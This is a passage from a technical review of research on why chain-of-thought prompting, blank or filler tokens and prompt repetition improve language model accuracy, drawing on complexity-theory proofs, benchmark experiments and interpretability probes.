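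A third transformer can then solve the original problem. It writes the 1,000 blanks itself and continues as the second transformer would, using about 2,000 steps in total. This is well below 100², or 10,000. So if *n* steps were as good as *n*², then *n*² steps would be as good as *n*³. Repeating the argument extends this to *n*⁵ and then to *n*⁹, which contradicts the gap already proved. (The numbers only illustrate how the budgets grow. Most of the technical work goes into getting a transformer to produce the blanks at the right time and to ignore them when it should.)

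The argument doesn't rely on the conjecture that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, or on any other conjecture. It supports stating a token budget with any claim about capability, because the set of solvable problems changes with the budget. But the classes ignore constant factors, so the theorem doesn't cover an increase such as doubling a budget from 1,000 tokens to 2,000. Budgets smaller than *n* remain an open question. Because the proof works by contradiction, it doesn't identify a familiar problem that needs the extra steps.

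### Blank tokens make the pass wider

In that proof, the blanks only make the input longer. A transformer can also compute at the blank positions, as it does with the filler tokens that sometimes raise scores in experiments.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that transformers with a polynomial number of blanks can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Earlier work had shown that they can't solve any problems outside TC⁰, so the new result is that they can solve all the problems in it. Blanks let the network check many combinations at once. For example, it can find out whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero by assigning one blank to each possible triple. For a list of 50 numbers, that takes 125,000 blanks.

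London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, reached a similar result by using each blank to represent a gate or a wire in a circuit, so that two layers of the transformer carry out one layer of the circuit. For constant precision, they proved that transformers with blanks can compute strictly more than transformers without them. For precision that grows with log *n*, they showed that transformers with blanks can compute everything in TC⁰, but couldn't prove that transformers without blanks can't.

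Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that the results about blanks mostly don't depend on details of the model, which can matter a lot in theoretical work of this kind. The results hold for the softmax attention of real models as well as the simplified attention common in proofs, and for a wide range of network widths. They do depend on numerical precision and the number of layers.

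Adding blanks doesn't add layers. With the cups, blanks might hold thousands of partial rearrangements, but merging them still takes successive rounds. If TC⁰ differs from NC¹, no polynomial number of blanks is enough to track the cups at every length. But when the model writes out the order CEBDA, that finished result enters at the first layer. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth to zero, and they use it to explain why dots didn't help in the experiment by Wei and colleagues.

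A network can also gain depth without writing extra tokens, by running some of its layers repeatedly. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that about log *n* repetitions, one for each round of merging, are enough to solve the cups problem. This adds serial computation that doesn't appear in the network's text.

London and Kanade tested blanks on parity (whether a string has an odd number of 1s). Whether one forward pass can compute parity for strings of any length depends on numerical precision, because parity is outside AC⁰, the limit for constant precision, but inside TC⁰. The work can also be split into parallel steps. One blank can check whether there is at least one 1, the next whether there are at least two, and so on, and the last layer combines the results.

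Two-layer transformers were trained on strings of 20 to 300 bits. Without blank tokens, their accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. With one blank per bit, they outperformed even models in which every position could see the whole string, which were themselves nearly perfect up to 200 bits. But this worked only because the training included the correct answer for each intermediate check. When trained on the final answer alone, none of the models did better than chance at any length.

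### Any fixed length fits in a large enough network

The limits on answering without extra tokens apply when inputs can be arbitrarily long. For any fixed length, a large enough network can do the task in one pass. In the most wasteful case, it could store the answer to every possible input.

Tracking the cups doesn't require a very large network. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers are enough to do any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do on an input of *n* symbols, where the brackets mean rounding up. They estimated that a 32-layer model, such as the smallest Llama 3.1, could handle 107 symbols, and the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B about 440,000. With the rounding that their formula requires, the guaranteed lengths are 64 and about 262,000. An 80-layer network with the right weights could therefore track the cups through a quarter of a million swaps without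 extra tokens.

The proof shows that such weights exist, not that training would find them. To test training, Merrill and Sabharwal trained networks on up to 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five items, then measured the longest sequence each network could handle with at least 95% accuracy, again with no written steps. Each doubling of that length took about 4.8 more layers. According to their fitted line, 6 layers can handle about 23 rearrangements and 24 layers about 310. Width helped far less, since doubling it added only about seven rearrangements. Training came close to the theory here, but the networks were trained on only one task.

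Language models learn from general text, and nothing guarantees that they find the same solution. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) warns that even results for realistic networks can overestimate what training achieves. Its proof uses softmax attention and heavily rounded numbers, as real models do, and shows that such a network can still imitate a Turing machine in about one token per step, but it lets the number of layers and the width grow slowly with the length of the computation.

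Researchers tested this by training small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by trial and error while writing down each step. The models started to fail once the text passed a certain length. Making them larger helped, but storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 had almost no effect. Models of the same size solved very hard puzzles if they could stop from time to time, write a summary and continue from the summary alone. So a model can't necessarily use every extra token it is allowed, even on a task it was trained to do in writing.

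### From theorems to a benchmark score

The results on answering at once hold whatever weights a transformer has. If the conjecture is true, no transformer of fixed depth can track the cups at every length in one pass, so no prompt could reveal an ability to do so. If such a transformer could track them at every length once it was allowed to write, added computation would have to be part of the explanation.

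A benchmark, however, has a finite set of questions, most of them short. The problems in MultiArith take only a few arithmetic operations, and a network with dozens of layers has enough layers to do them in series. The theorems therefore don't show that text-davinci-002 needed written steps to do better on these problems. They also don't show that adding two 20-digit numbers requires written steps. Addition is in TC⁰ at any length, so some transformer can do it in one pass with enough blanks. If a real model fails at such sums until it writes out the steps, the more likely reason is that it didn't learn a one-pass method in training.

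The results about what written steps make possible are weaker evidence about a given model, because they show only that some weights would work. Polynomially many steps are enough for every problem in P, but this doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve a particular one. Similarly, the Turing completeness of prompting doesn't make every model a general-purpose computer.

The theory is more useful for predicting how the gain from extra tokens should vary. If written steps help by adding serial computation, accuracy without them should fall as the number of dependent steps rises, and models with more layers should handle more steps before it falls. Writing out the intermediate results should restore accuracy. Blank tokens should help mainly when a problem splits into parts that don't depend on one another, and a few words of preamble should do little for a long problem. A tester can check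 these predictions on an ordinary model by varying the length of the problem while keeping its subject and wording the same.

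## Experiments that alter the written reasoning

Wei and colleagues tested some of the rival explanations in the 2022 paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting. They kept the questions the same and changed what the model wrote before or after its answer. Later researchers put mistakes into the worked examples, removed the examples, or changed how the software picked the first token.

### Equations, dots and reasoning after the answer

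Each prompt contained solved problems, and the model followed their form when it answered a new one. In one version, each solution was an equation. In another, it was a row of dots, one for each character of the equation. In a third, the full reasoning came after the answer. The table shows the scores of Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion weights, on GSM8K and on a toy task of joining the last letters of two names ("Amy Brown" gives "yn").

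| What the model writes | Purpose of the condition | GSM8K | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Baseline | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Reasoning, then answer | Ordinary chain of thought | 14.3% | 77.5% |
| Equation, then answer | To see whether the equation alone explains the gain | 5.4% | – |
| Dots, then answer | To see whether extra computation alone explains it | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| Answer, then reasoning | To see whether reasoning helps just by activating relevant knowledge | 6.1% | 0.0% |

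On GSM8K, none of the substitutes beat a direct answer. The version that put the reasoning after the answer also gives some evidence about whether the information in the prompt helped, although Wei and colleagues didn't design it for that purpose. Its prompt still contained complete worked solutions, which LaMDA could draw on before it answered. If those solutions had supplied a method that the model could apply immediately, the score should have risen. The solutions helped only when they led the model to write its own steps first.

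Extra tokens weren't enough by themselves, even when they were words. Given the same worked examples, smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 3.2% to 1.6% for a LaMDA with 8 billion weights, while it rose from 17.9% to 56.9% for the largest PaLM. So a model has to be able to write mostly correct steps before the extra computation helps, and it gets that ability from training.

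Wei and colleagues think the equations failed because GSM8K questions are too hard to translate into an equation without first reasoning in words. In their example, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote "(4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6". When it reasoned in words, it worked out that he scored 5 points in the second half and 9 in total. The equation mixes up minutes and points but happens to equal 9, the right answer, so LaMDA also made an arithmetic error. On ASDiv, a set of easier word problems, equations gave nearly all the benefit of full reasoning, raising accuracy from 40.1% with direct answers to 45.9%, compared with 46.6% for full reasoning.

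These results are weak evidence about later models. LaMDA could solve so few GSM8K problems that it may have lacked any skill that extra working space could improve. The rows of dots matched the length of the equation, which is usually much shorter than a chain of thought, so the dots gave the model fewer extra forward passes than the reasoning did. Brauer and colleagues found that filler improved DeepSeek V3's performance, so the negative result doesn't hold for all newer models. The version that put the reasoning after the answer is also hard to repeat on a current reasoning model, because the model normally writes out its working before it begins the visible reply.

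### Worked examples with wrong reasoning

If worked examples help by teaching a method, examples with a wrong method should make the model perform worse. Wang, Min and colleagues tested this on text-davinci-002 in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022). One of their examples asks how many chocolates are left if Leah has 32, her sister has 42 and they eat 35. The correct solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The altered solution starts from the sister having 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get the same answer, 39.

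On 800 GSM8K problems, the model scored 15.4% with answer-only examples, 48.5% with examples that had valid reasoning and 39.5% with examples that had invalid reasoning. Invalid reasoning thus produced almost three quarters of the gain that valid reasoning did. The share was similar on a set of factual questions that take two steps, such as naming someone's grandchild. The model didn't copy the invalid reasoning. When its final answer was right, its own steps were almost always valid.

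This weakens the supplied-information explanation, because the model can't have learned a correct method from examples that don't contain one. Wang and colleagues conclude that it had learned to reason in its original training and that the examples mainly brought out this skill. They go a little too far in calling the link between valid examples and good answers weak. Valid reasoning in the prompt did help, though much less than one might expect. On the 196 problems where only one of the two prompts led to the right answer, the valid examples did so on 134 and the invalid ones on 62.

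The examples also seem to show the model that it should write steps, in order, about the question it was given. In a further test, Wang and colleagues kept the question about Leah but followed it with a solution about the length of Patricia's hair, with different numbers. Accuracy fell to 11.0%, lower than with no reasoning at all. Of the 20 answers they read from this test, 15 contained irrelevant reasoning, often about stock subjects such as cats and dogs. When they instead shuffled the steps of the correct solutions, accuracy was 23.1%. The irrelevant solutions also gave the model extra forward passes, but these did not help without relevant content.

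Critics objected that such studies covered only a few fairly easy tasks. In response, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 tasks on which earlier language models had done worse than the average human rater. They gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on program code, three examples per task, with valid reasoning, invalid reasoning or only the answers. In one of the invalid examples, the written reasoning is that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018. Averaged over all the tasks, Codex did almost as well with invalid reasoning as with valid reasoning, and better than with answers alone, although the ranking of the three varied a lot from task to task.

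While preparing the prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found that at least three of the published "valid" ones contained mistakes. In one, −41 became −61 halfway through a multiplication, but the result was still 123, the correct product for −41. The researchers who wrote the prompts confirmed the errors. Nobody had noticed them from the scores, which suggests that the logic in the examples mattered little. But Schaeffer and colleagues tested only one model, and all their faulty examples ended with the right answer, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the answers are wrong too.

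More recent models depend on examples even less. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested open models from several families on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step. For the stronger models, adding worked examples brought no reliable improvement, even when a more advanced model had written them. Replacing words in the examples with "XXX" usually lowered accuracy only slightly. Older or very small models, such as LLaMA2-7B, improved with examples, so the information in the examples probably still explains part of the benefit for those models.

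Cheng and colleagues also found that some of the apparent benefit of examples came from the scoring software. Common test programs took the last number in the output as the answer, but the models had put their answers in a box, as instructed. Examples led the models to use a format that the software could read. Once Cheng and colleagues corrected the software, the models generally did best without examples. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.0% on GSM8K when the software searched for the dataset's own answer marker, and 86.9% when the researchers had the model restate its final number. A tester who saw only the 3.0% score could easily conclude that the model was unable to solve the problems, when the fault was in the format of its answers.

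In all these studies, the researchers altered the examples but let the model write its own reasoning. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proposes a more direct test that alters the model's own text before it gives the final answer. For each question, the tester would compare a direct answer with the answers that follow the model's own reasoning, a correct solution, a solution with one small error, and irrelevant text of the same length. If the apple problem's "23 − 20 = 3" became "23 − 20 = 4" and the model then answered 10, it would be using the written step. If it still answered 9, it might have computed the result without relying on that step or noticed the mistake. Boman reports no results from this test.

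### Reasoning that nobody asked for

If the skill is already in the weights, it should sometimes appear without examples or instructions. Wang and Zhou found such cases by starting the model's answer with each of the ten most likely first tokens. One problem was to find the total price of 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. With greedy decoding, PaLM-2 Large answered $60, and several other first tokens led to the same wrong answer. But the answer from the tenth token began "We can calculate", worked through the full price and the discount, and reached the correct total of $64.

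Wang and Zhou measured the model's confidence in each answer as the average gap in probability between the most likely and second most likely tokens at each position in the final answer. The gap was 0.029 for the greedy answer of $60 and 0.994 for $64. On 88 of the first 100 GSM8K problems, the answer with the highest confidence followed a chain of thought. Choosing by confidence gave 72 correct answers, compared with 44 for greedy decoding and 37 for choosing the text with the highest overall probability. The method also raised the score of Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, from 9.9% to 25.1% on the full GSM8K test.

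This is good evidence that the model already had the ability, since the prompt contained only the question and the weights didn't change. The chain of thought that worked through the discount was among its likely continuations, but greedy decoding didn't select it.

The model still needed the extra tokens, though. In the published example, the openings that led straight to an answer gave $60, and $64 appeared only after the model wrote out the calculation. The experiment therefore shows that the model could already solve such problems in writing, not that it could solve them in one forward pass. The method also generates ten answers for each one it keeps, so it uses several times as much computation as greedy decoding, although voting over ten ordinary samples helped far less.

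Wang and Zhou got better results from an ordinary prompt than from this search. PaLM-2 Large scored 75.1% on GSM8K with one answer per question when they asked it to reason step by step, compared with 63.2% when they took the most confident of ten answers without asking for reasoning. This may be because none of the ten openings led to a useful chain of thought for some questions.

The hidden skill also had limits. Wang and Zhou asked the model whether a coin was still heads up after several people had each either flipped it or left it alone. Their method raised accuracy from 70% to 94% with two people, but only from 48% to 55%, barely above chance, with four. The model often wrote out each step but lost track of the coin. It generally found correct chains of reasoning when a solution took one or two steps and began to struggle at three. In theory, writing down the coin's state after each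 person should make four people no harder than two, except that there are more chances to slip. This model evidently couldn't do this reliably, and extra tokens couldn't make up for that.

### Calculation benefits most

If a chain of thought helps by adding serial computation, it should help most on tasks with many dependent steps. *To CoT or not to CoT?* has the broadest evidence on this, with 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers at three research conferences in 2024. On average, a chain of thought raised scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 points on maths and 6.9 points on logic. On everything else, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. The paper doesn't count this small rise as a success, because a chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer, and a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount, for example by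 combining direct answers to several prompts.

New tests of 14 models on 20 datasets found the same pattern. A chain of thought gave little or no benefit on questions that called for common sense or reading comprehension, even when they required some reasoning. The contrast also appeared within MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many school and university subjects. Up to 95% of the total gain there came from questions where an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's output. Because the model may have written the sign, this split partly reflects how the model answered. Still, it suggests that a chain of thought helps almost only when the model uses it to calculate.

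A chain of thought could help with calculation in two ways. It could help the model decide what to do, or help it carry out the steps. *To CoT or not to CoT?* separates planning from execution by having models first write a formal plan, which is a short Python program for maths problems and a set of logical formulas for logic problems. For the cafeteria, the plan might be a program that subtracts 20 from 23 and adds 6. There are then three ways to get the answer:

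- The model reads its plan and answers at once.
- The model works through the plan step by step in writing.
- Separate software, such as a Python interpreter, runs the plan.

On many of the datasets and models, having a plan didn't account for most of the gain. To perform well, the model usually had to write out the intermediate results too, especially in maths. Outside software did better still in most cases.

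The first of these methods is the informative one, because the model writes many tokens and states exactly what needs doing before it answers. If a chain of thought worked mainly by reminding the model of the right method, this should have produced most of the improvement. It usually didn't, which is the best evidence in these experiments for added computation, particularly serial computation, in which each written result feeds the next step. The evidence isn't conclusive, because models were trained on many worked solutions and may do better with a familiar kind of text.

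The result seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' view that words help a model understand the question, but the difference may come from the models. LaMDA often couldn't turn a GSM8K question into a correct equation, so it needed help with planning. The models from 2024 could usually write a workable program, and their main difficulty was carrying it out. Wei and colleagues' results with an external calculator fit this explanation. Using the calculator for the arithmetic in the written reasoning raised scores on most tasks. LaMDA rose from 57.9% to 69.3% on MAWPS, a collection of easier word problems, but only from 14.3% to 17.8% on GSM8K, so most of its failures on GSM8K weren't just calculation errors.

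### Models that write their working anyway

As Meincke and colleagues found in their 2025 report from the Wharton School, asking for step-by-step reasoning makes little difference to models that already reason by default. Pushkin and colleagues repeated the original experiment with "Let's think step by step" on three open models released in 2024. They compared it with giving the model only the question, and with giving it up to 16 human-written worked examples. These are the GSM8K scores:

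| Model | Question only | With the sentence | Best with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B, specialised in maths | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general-purpose | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general-purpose | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

The sentence added about 2 points for Mathstral and Qwen and 14 for Llama, compared with 30 for text-davinci-002 in 2022. Pushkin and colleagues give a problem about mixing fruit drinks that suggests why Llama still benefited. Mathstral worked through the steps and reached the correct answer of 15 litres. Llama's response began with "16 liters", reached 15 partway through the explanation, and then gave reasons for returning to 16. Its reasoning came after its answer, as LaMDA's did in Wei and colleagues' experiment, where this order brought no gain. However, Pushkin and colleagues picked the problem to show the contrast, and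 Llama sometimes reasons well without the added sentence.

Llama's scores also bear on whether prompts help by supplying information. A sentence with no mathematical content raised its score slightly more than the best set of worked examples did. The human-written examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points, which Pushkin and colleagues attribute to having to match an unfamiliar style and format. When they used solutions that Mathstral had written itself, it scored up to 85.5%. Companies often publish scores from prompts with worked examples, and Mathstral's official GSM8K score of 77.1% was well below its score when given only the question.

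Pushkin and colleagues expect that as models improve, they will eventually do better when left to answer freely than when given human-written prompts. Their results don't show this yet, since the sentence still helped all three models. They also tested only models with 7 or 8 billion weights, on one set of school-level problems.

Written reasoning may still be as useful as before, even though asking for it now has less effect. In 2022, a model that wasn't asked to reason usually answered at once. Today, a model given only the question often writes much the same steps as one told to write them, so the two conditions involve similar amounts of computation. The difference between them should therefore be small whether the request reveals existing ability or adds computation. To measure what the written steps contribute to a current model's answers, a tester has to prevent the model from writing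 them or replace them with text that carries no information.

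## Experiments that add tokens with no reasoning in them

Suppose a model solves more maths problems when each is followed by the same count from 1 to 300. The count can't have supplied a hint, because it is the same for every problem, and the model hasn't had extra attempts. Either the network did useful computation at the added positions, or the unusual prompt made it use an ability it already had. Researchers can partly distinguish these explanations by changing what they tell the model about the filler, where they put the filler, and which parts of the text the network can use while processing the filler.

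### How a row of dots can do work

At every position in a text, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Later positions can use these hidden states through attention, the mechanism that passes information between positions. When dots follow a question, the network can therefore combine parts of the question at each dot and store the result in that dot's hidden states. It can then use these results when it starts the answer, even though they don't appear in the text.

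For *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) built a puzzle that suits this arrangement. The model gets a list of two-digit codes and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero, adding each digit position separately and keeping only the last digit of each sum. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three codes add up to 10 and so do the second digits, which leaves 0 in both positions.

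The list has six pairs. In one layer, the model can add 73 and 27 at one dot and the other pairs at the other dots. In the next layer, it can check at each dot whether the list contains a third code that brings that pair's sum to zero. At the answer position, it then only has to detect whether any of these checks succeeded.

This works because no pair depends on the result of another. The essay *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* warns against overinterpreting the result for that reason.

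### Early failures, and a success that needed special training

In the 2022 test by Wei and colleagues, the string of dots was only as long as an equation. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removed that weakness by replacing a model's chain of thought with strings of "..." of many lengths, up to that of the longest of 100 chains the model had written. The filler didn't help. Pfau and colleagues report the same for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 on common question-answering and maths tests.

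Pfau and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch to find out whether transformers were unable to use filler or just hadn't learned to. It had four layers and 34 million weights, and they trained it on 10 million of their puzzles. On lists of 12 codes, it scored 100% with dots. Without dots, the same kind of network scored 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data. On lists of six codes, the network could learn the task with or without dots.

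Their second task was to count the pairs that add up to zero, but they disguised the codes and gave the key only at the end of the list, so the network couldn't start work while reading the codes. The filler in this task repeated the list, with dots in between. Accuracy was 78.7% without filler, 93.6% with it and 95.1% with written steps, so filler produced about 90% of the gain in accuracy that written steps did.

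These networks had unusual help from their training data. In the first task, half of the training examples had a written solution in place of the dots. The solution listed the sums of the pairs, which showed the network a method whose parts it could carry out in parallel. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, the same as without filler. Written solutions in which each step depended on the one before didn't teach the network to use dots either. Most explanations people write are of this kind, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

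In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained a model on pauses from the start. They inserted a special pause token at random places in the training text and didn't penalise the model for failing to predict it. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary, this improved scores on a range of benchmarks, while adding pauses only in later training gave mixed results.

### Greenblatt's test of newer models

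Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that many newer models benefit without any such training. The test used 3,000 computer-generated sums and 907 fairly easy competition problems. The sums had five to seven operations on numbers from −99 to 99, such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means division rounded down to a whole number. The competition problems came mostly from an American contest for middle schools and from little-known Hungarian contests. Greenblatt avoided better-known collections because Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, solved 80–90% of their problems without reasoning, regardless of difficulty, which suggests it had memorised answers.

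Each prompt began with ten solved problems from the same set and included an instruction to reply with only a number. In one condition, the problem then appeared several times, labelled "repeat 2", "repeat 3" and so on. In another, it appeared once, followed by the word "Filler" and a count. Greenblatt started the replies of Anthropic's models with "Answer:" so that they would answer without reasoning first. Other companies' models don't allow this, so their prompts ended with "Answer:" instead.

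| Model | Sums: no filler | Ten repeats | Count to 100 | Competition: no filler | Five repeats | Count to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% | 46.1–47.1% | 53.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% | 27.0% | 31.0% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.2% | 15.5% | 15.0% | 31.6% | 35.8% | 32.7% |
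| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.2% | 14.3% | 20.2% | 22.4% | 20.8% |

(Greenblatt measured Gemini's competition score without filler twice.)

The gains for Opus 4.5 are far too large to be chance. GPT-4.1 gained nothing on the sums and nothing clear from counting. Its small gain from repeats on the competition problems could be luck, because Greenblatt made so many comparisons. The oldest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, whose score on the competition problems rose from 19.2% to 21.9% with repeats, so the effect existed for some time before anyone noticed it.

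Most of the benefit comes from the first few repeats. In a longer series of tests on the sums, Opus 4.5 scored 46.2% with one copy of the problem, 55.1% with two and 60.4% with ten, then stayed level up to forty. Counting to 1,000 gave 55.5%, less than counting to 100. Greenblatt estimates that, for models that can use them, repeats make it possible to solve problems that would take a strong student about 1.3 times as long as those the models can solve without repeats.

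### Is the filler a cue?

A reader suggested in the comments that Opus 4.5 might be responding to the prompt's wording, which promised "extra space to process the problem". Greenblatt tested this on the competition problems:

- With the usual explanation and a count to 300, the model scored 51.1%.
- With the count described as a distraction, it scored 51.1%.
- With the count but no explanation, it scored 50.4%.
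- With the explanation but no count, it scored 45.8%, against 45.2% for the plain problem.

The gain came from the tokens, and promising them had almost no effect on its own. Rows of "..." and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as counting.

Another test is to put the filler before the question. The model's computation at each token can use only that token and earlier ones, so at filler tokens placed there it can't use the question, although the filler could still act as a cue. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, compared the two placements using the word "pause" repeated many times. On products of two four-digit numbers, Opus 4.5 scored 71.8% without filler, 80.7% with it after the question and 73.4% with it before. Brauer and colleagues found no gain in their models from filler before the question.

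The case for added computation is therefore good for Opus 4.5, but weaker for some other models. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B the same kind of multiplication problems without solved examples, and adding a count as filler raised its score from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked the filler positions from drawing on any earlier text, including the question, the score was still 60.7%. Those positions couldn't have worked on the numbers in the question, so this gain must have another source, perhaps a change in how the answer position spreads its attention over the text.

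In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) argue that meaningless tokens rescale and shift the network's activity at the meaningful ones, which helps the network use important information better. They also report improving scores by adjusting the activity directly. If an adjustment gives the same benefit with no extra tokens, the extra positions weren't necessary, and the gain looks more like an ability the model already had.

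Filler can also disrupt a model's behaviour. Baherwani and colleagues tested 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3.5-397B, which scored 90.6% on the multiplication problems after ten solved examples. The Fibonacci numbers raised the score by 1.5 points, but lists of animals, fruits or colours lowered it to nearly zero because the model wrote at length instead of giving short answers. Something similar might explain why Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 53.2% to 31.8% on Greenblatt's sums. Counting raised the same model's score on the competition problems, so it can use filler in some cases.

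Filler can also seem to help more than it does. When Baherwani and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 to write the filler itself, it wrote out real reasoning in about 60% of its replies. Discarding those replies leaves mostly easier problems, which inflates the score. Opus 4.6 wrote out reasoning in about 90% of its replies, and its maker doesn't let users begin the reply for it. Its apparent rise from 61.7% to 91.7% on sums like Greenblatt's is therefore poor evidence that filler helps. When the researchers began the reply for Opus 4.5, its score rose from 45.8% to 57.0%, close to Greenblatt's result.

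Findings differ on which models benefit. Greenblatt found that stronger models tended to gain more from filler. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) reports the largest gain, up to 12.4 points, in the smallest open model tested, which has 1.7 billion weights, and little gain in the larger ones. But that figure is the best result from many combinations of filler type and length, on multiple-choice questions, and filler may change which letter a small model picks for reasons unrelated to solving the problem. With more than 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy fell to between 20% and 30% in nearly all cases, about what guessing among four options would give.

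### Reading the question twice

Repeating a prompt adds token positions, as filler does, but it also shows the model the problem again. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) studied this second benefit in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. When a model first reads a prompt, its hidden states for early words can't include information from later ones. In a second copy, every word comes after the entire first copy, so its hidden states can use information from the full prompt.

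The researchers tested seven models from four companies, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and told them not to reason. Giving the prompt twice significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and significantly reduced it in none. Their standard for significance was looser than usual, but chance alone would have produced only three or four improvements. The largest gains came where order matters most. In one task, the model is given 50 names and then asked for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 21.3% of these right with one copy of the prompt and 97.3% with two. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions also improved more when the options came before the question.

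Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length gave no improvement, so for these models and tasks the gain came from the repeated content. Repetition is hard to classify under the four explanations. The second copy supplies no new information in the ordinary sense. The network does compute more, but the benefit depends on having the question available while it processes the list. Pfau and colleagues' second task has the same structure, with the key at the end.

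Filler may still help the models that showed no clear gain from full stops. Leviathan and colleagues told the models to ignore the full stops. Brauer and colleagues included dots in the solved examples and found that dots produced large gains in DeepSeek V3 on other tasks. In Greenblatt's data, repeating the problem and counting helped Opus 4.5 about equally, which suggests that a second reading added little for that model. GPT-5.2 gained 8.3 points on the sums from repeats and only 1.2 from counting, so rereading probably accounts for most of its gain.

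When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repeating the prompt made a significant difference in only 6 of 28 tests, improving results in five and worsening them in one. They point out that a model's written reasoning often starts by restating the question, so some of the benefit of a chain of thought may come from this repetition. *PARTREP* (2026) extends the method by learning which parts of a prompt to repeat, though it needs separate training for each model.

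### Looking inside the filler

If a model works on the problem at the filler positions, its hidden states there should contain traces of that work. *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Bharadwaj, 2024) was an early attempt to find them, in a small network trained on Pfau and colleagues' first puzzle. It used the logit lens, which converts a hidden state into the token the network would produce if it stopped at that layer. In the first two layers, the lens mostly showed numbers from the calculation. By the last layer, the filler dot ranked first, often with a number from the hidden steps second. However, half of the network's training examples had included written steps, so the second-ranked number could just reflect what it had learned from those examples.

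Brauer and colleagues examined two large models that had no special training with filler, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one question, the models had to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Under the logit lens, the first number tended to appear at the early filler dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When a model answered incorrectly, the two numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing.

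A number can be readable from the hidden states without the model using it, so they also tested whether changing those states changed the answer. They took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, such as the ages at which two people died, and copied the model's hidden states at the dots from the first question into its run on the second. On average, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible outputs, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The answer therefore depended on information at the dots, though the 13% rate suggests that the model also drew on the question directly.

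The same method worked for values that the model had to calculate. In one problem, ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, and the model must find 3da − 79. That takes four operations in a row, which give 102, 81, 243 and 164. DeepSeek V3 gained the most from filler on problems of this type. The dots may have helped without adding serial steps. DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, probably enough for four operations, and the dots may let it use those layers more reliably.

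The lens results fit this reading. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as when the model answered immediately, but they were spread over more positions. With a written solution, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues caution that this is a visual comparison on one task.

Their results also show that filler can help with more than arithmetic, at least on short artificial tasks. Greenblatt's results left this open, because even the competition problems involve a lot of arithmetic, so a model that only calculated better would do better on them too. Brauer and colleagues asked questions such as what the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana is, and adding dots raised DeepSeek V3's score from 61% to 70%. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests, all 17 kinds of filler helped Qwen3-235B count the variables in a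 piece of code.

### Six points out of forty-five

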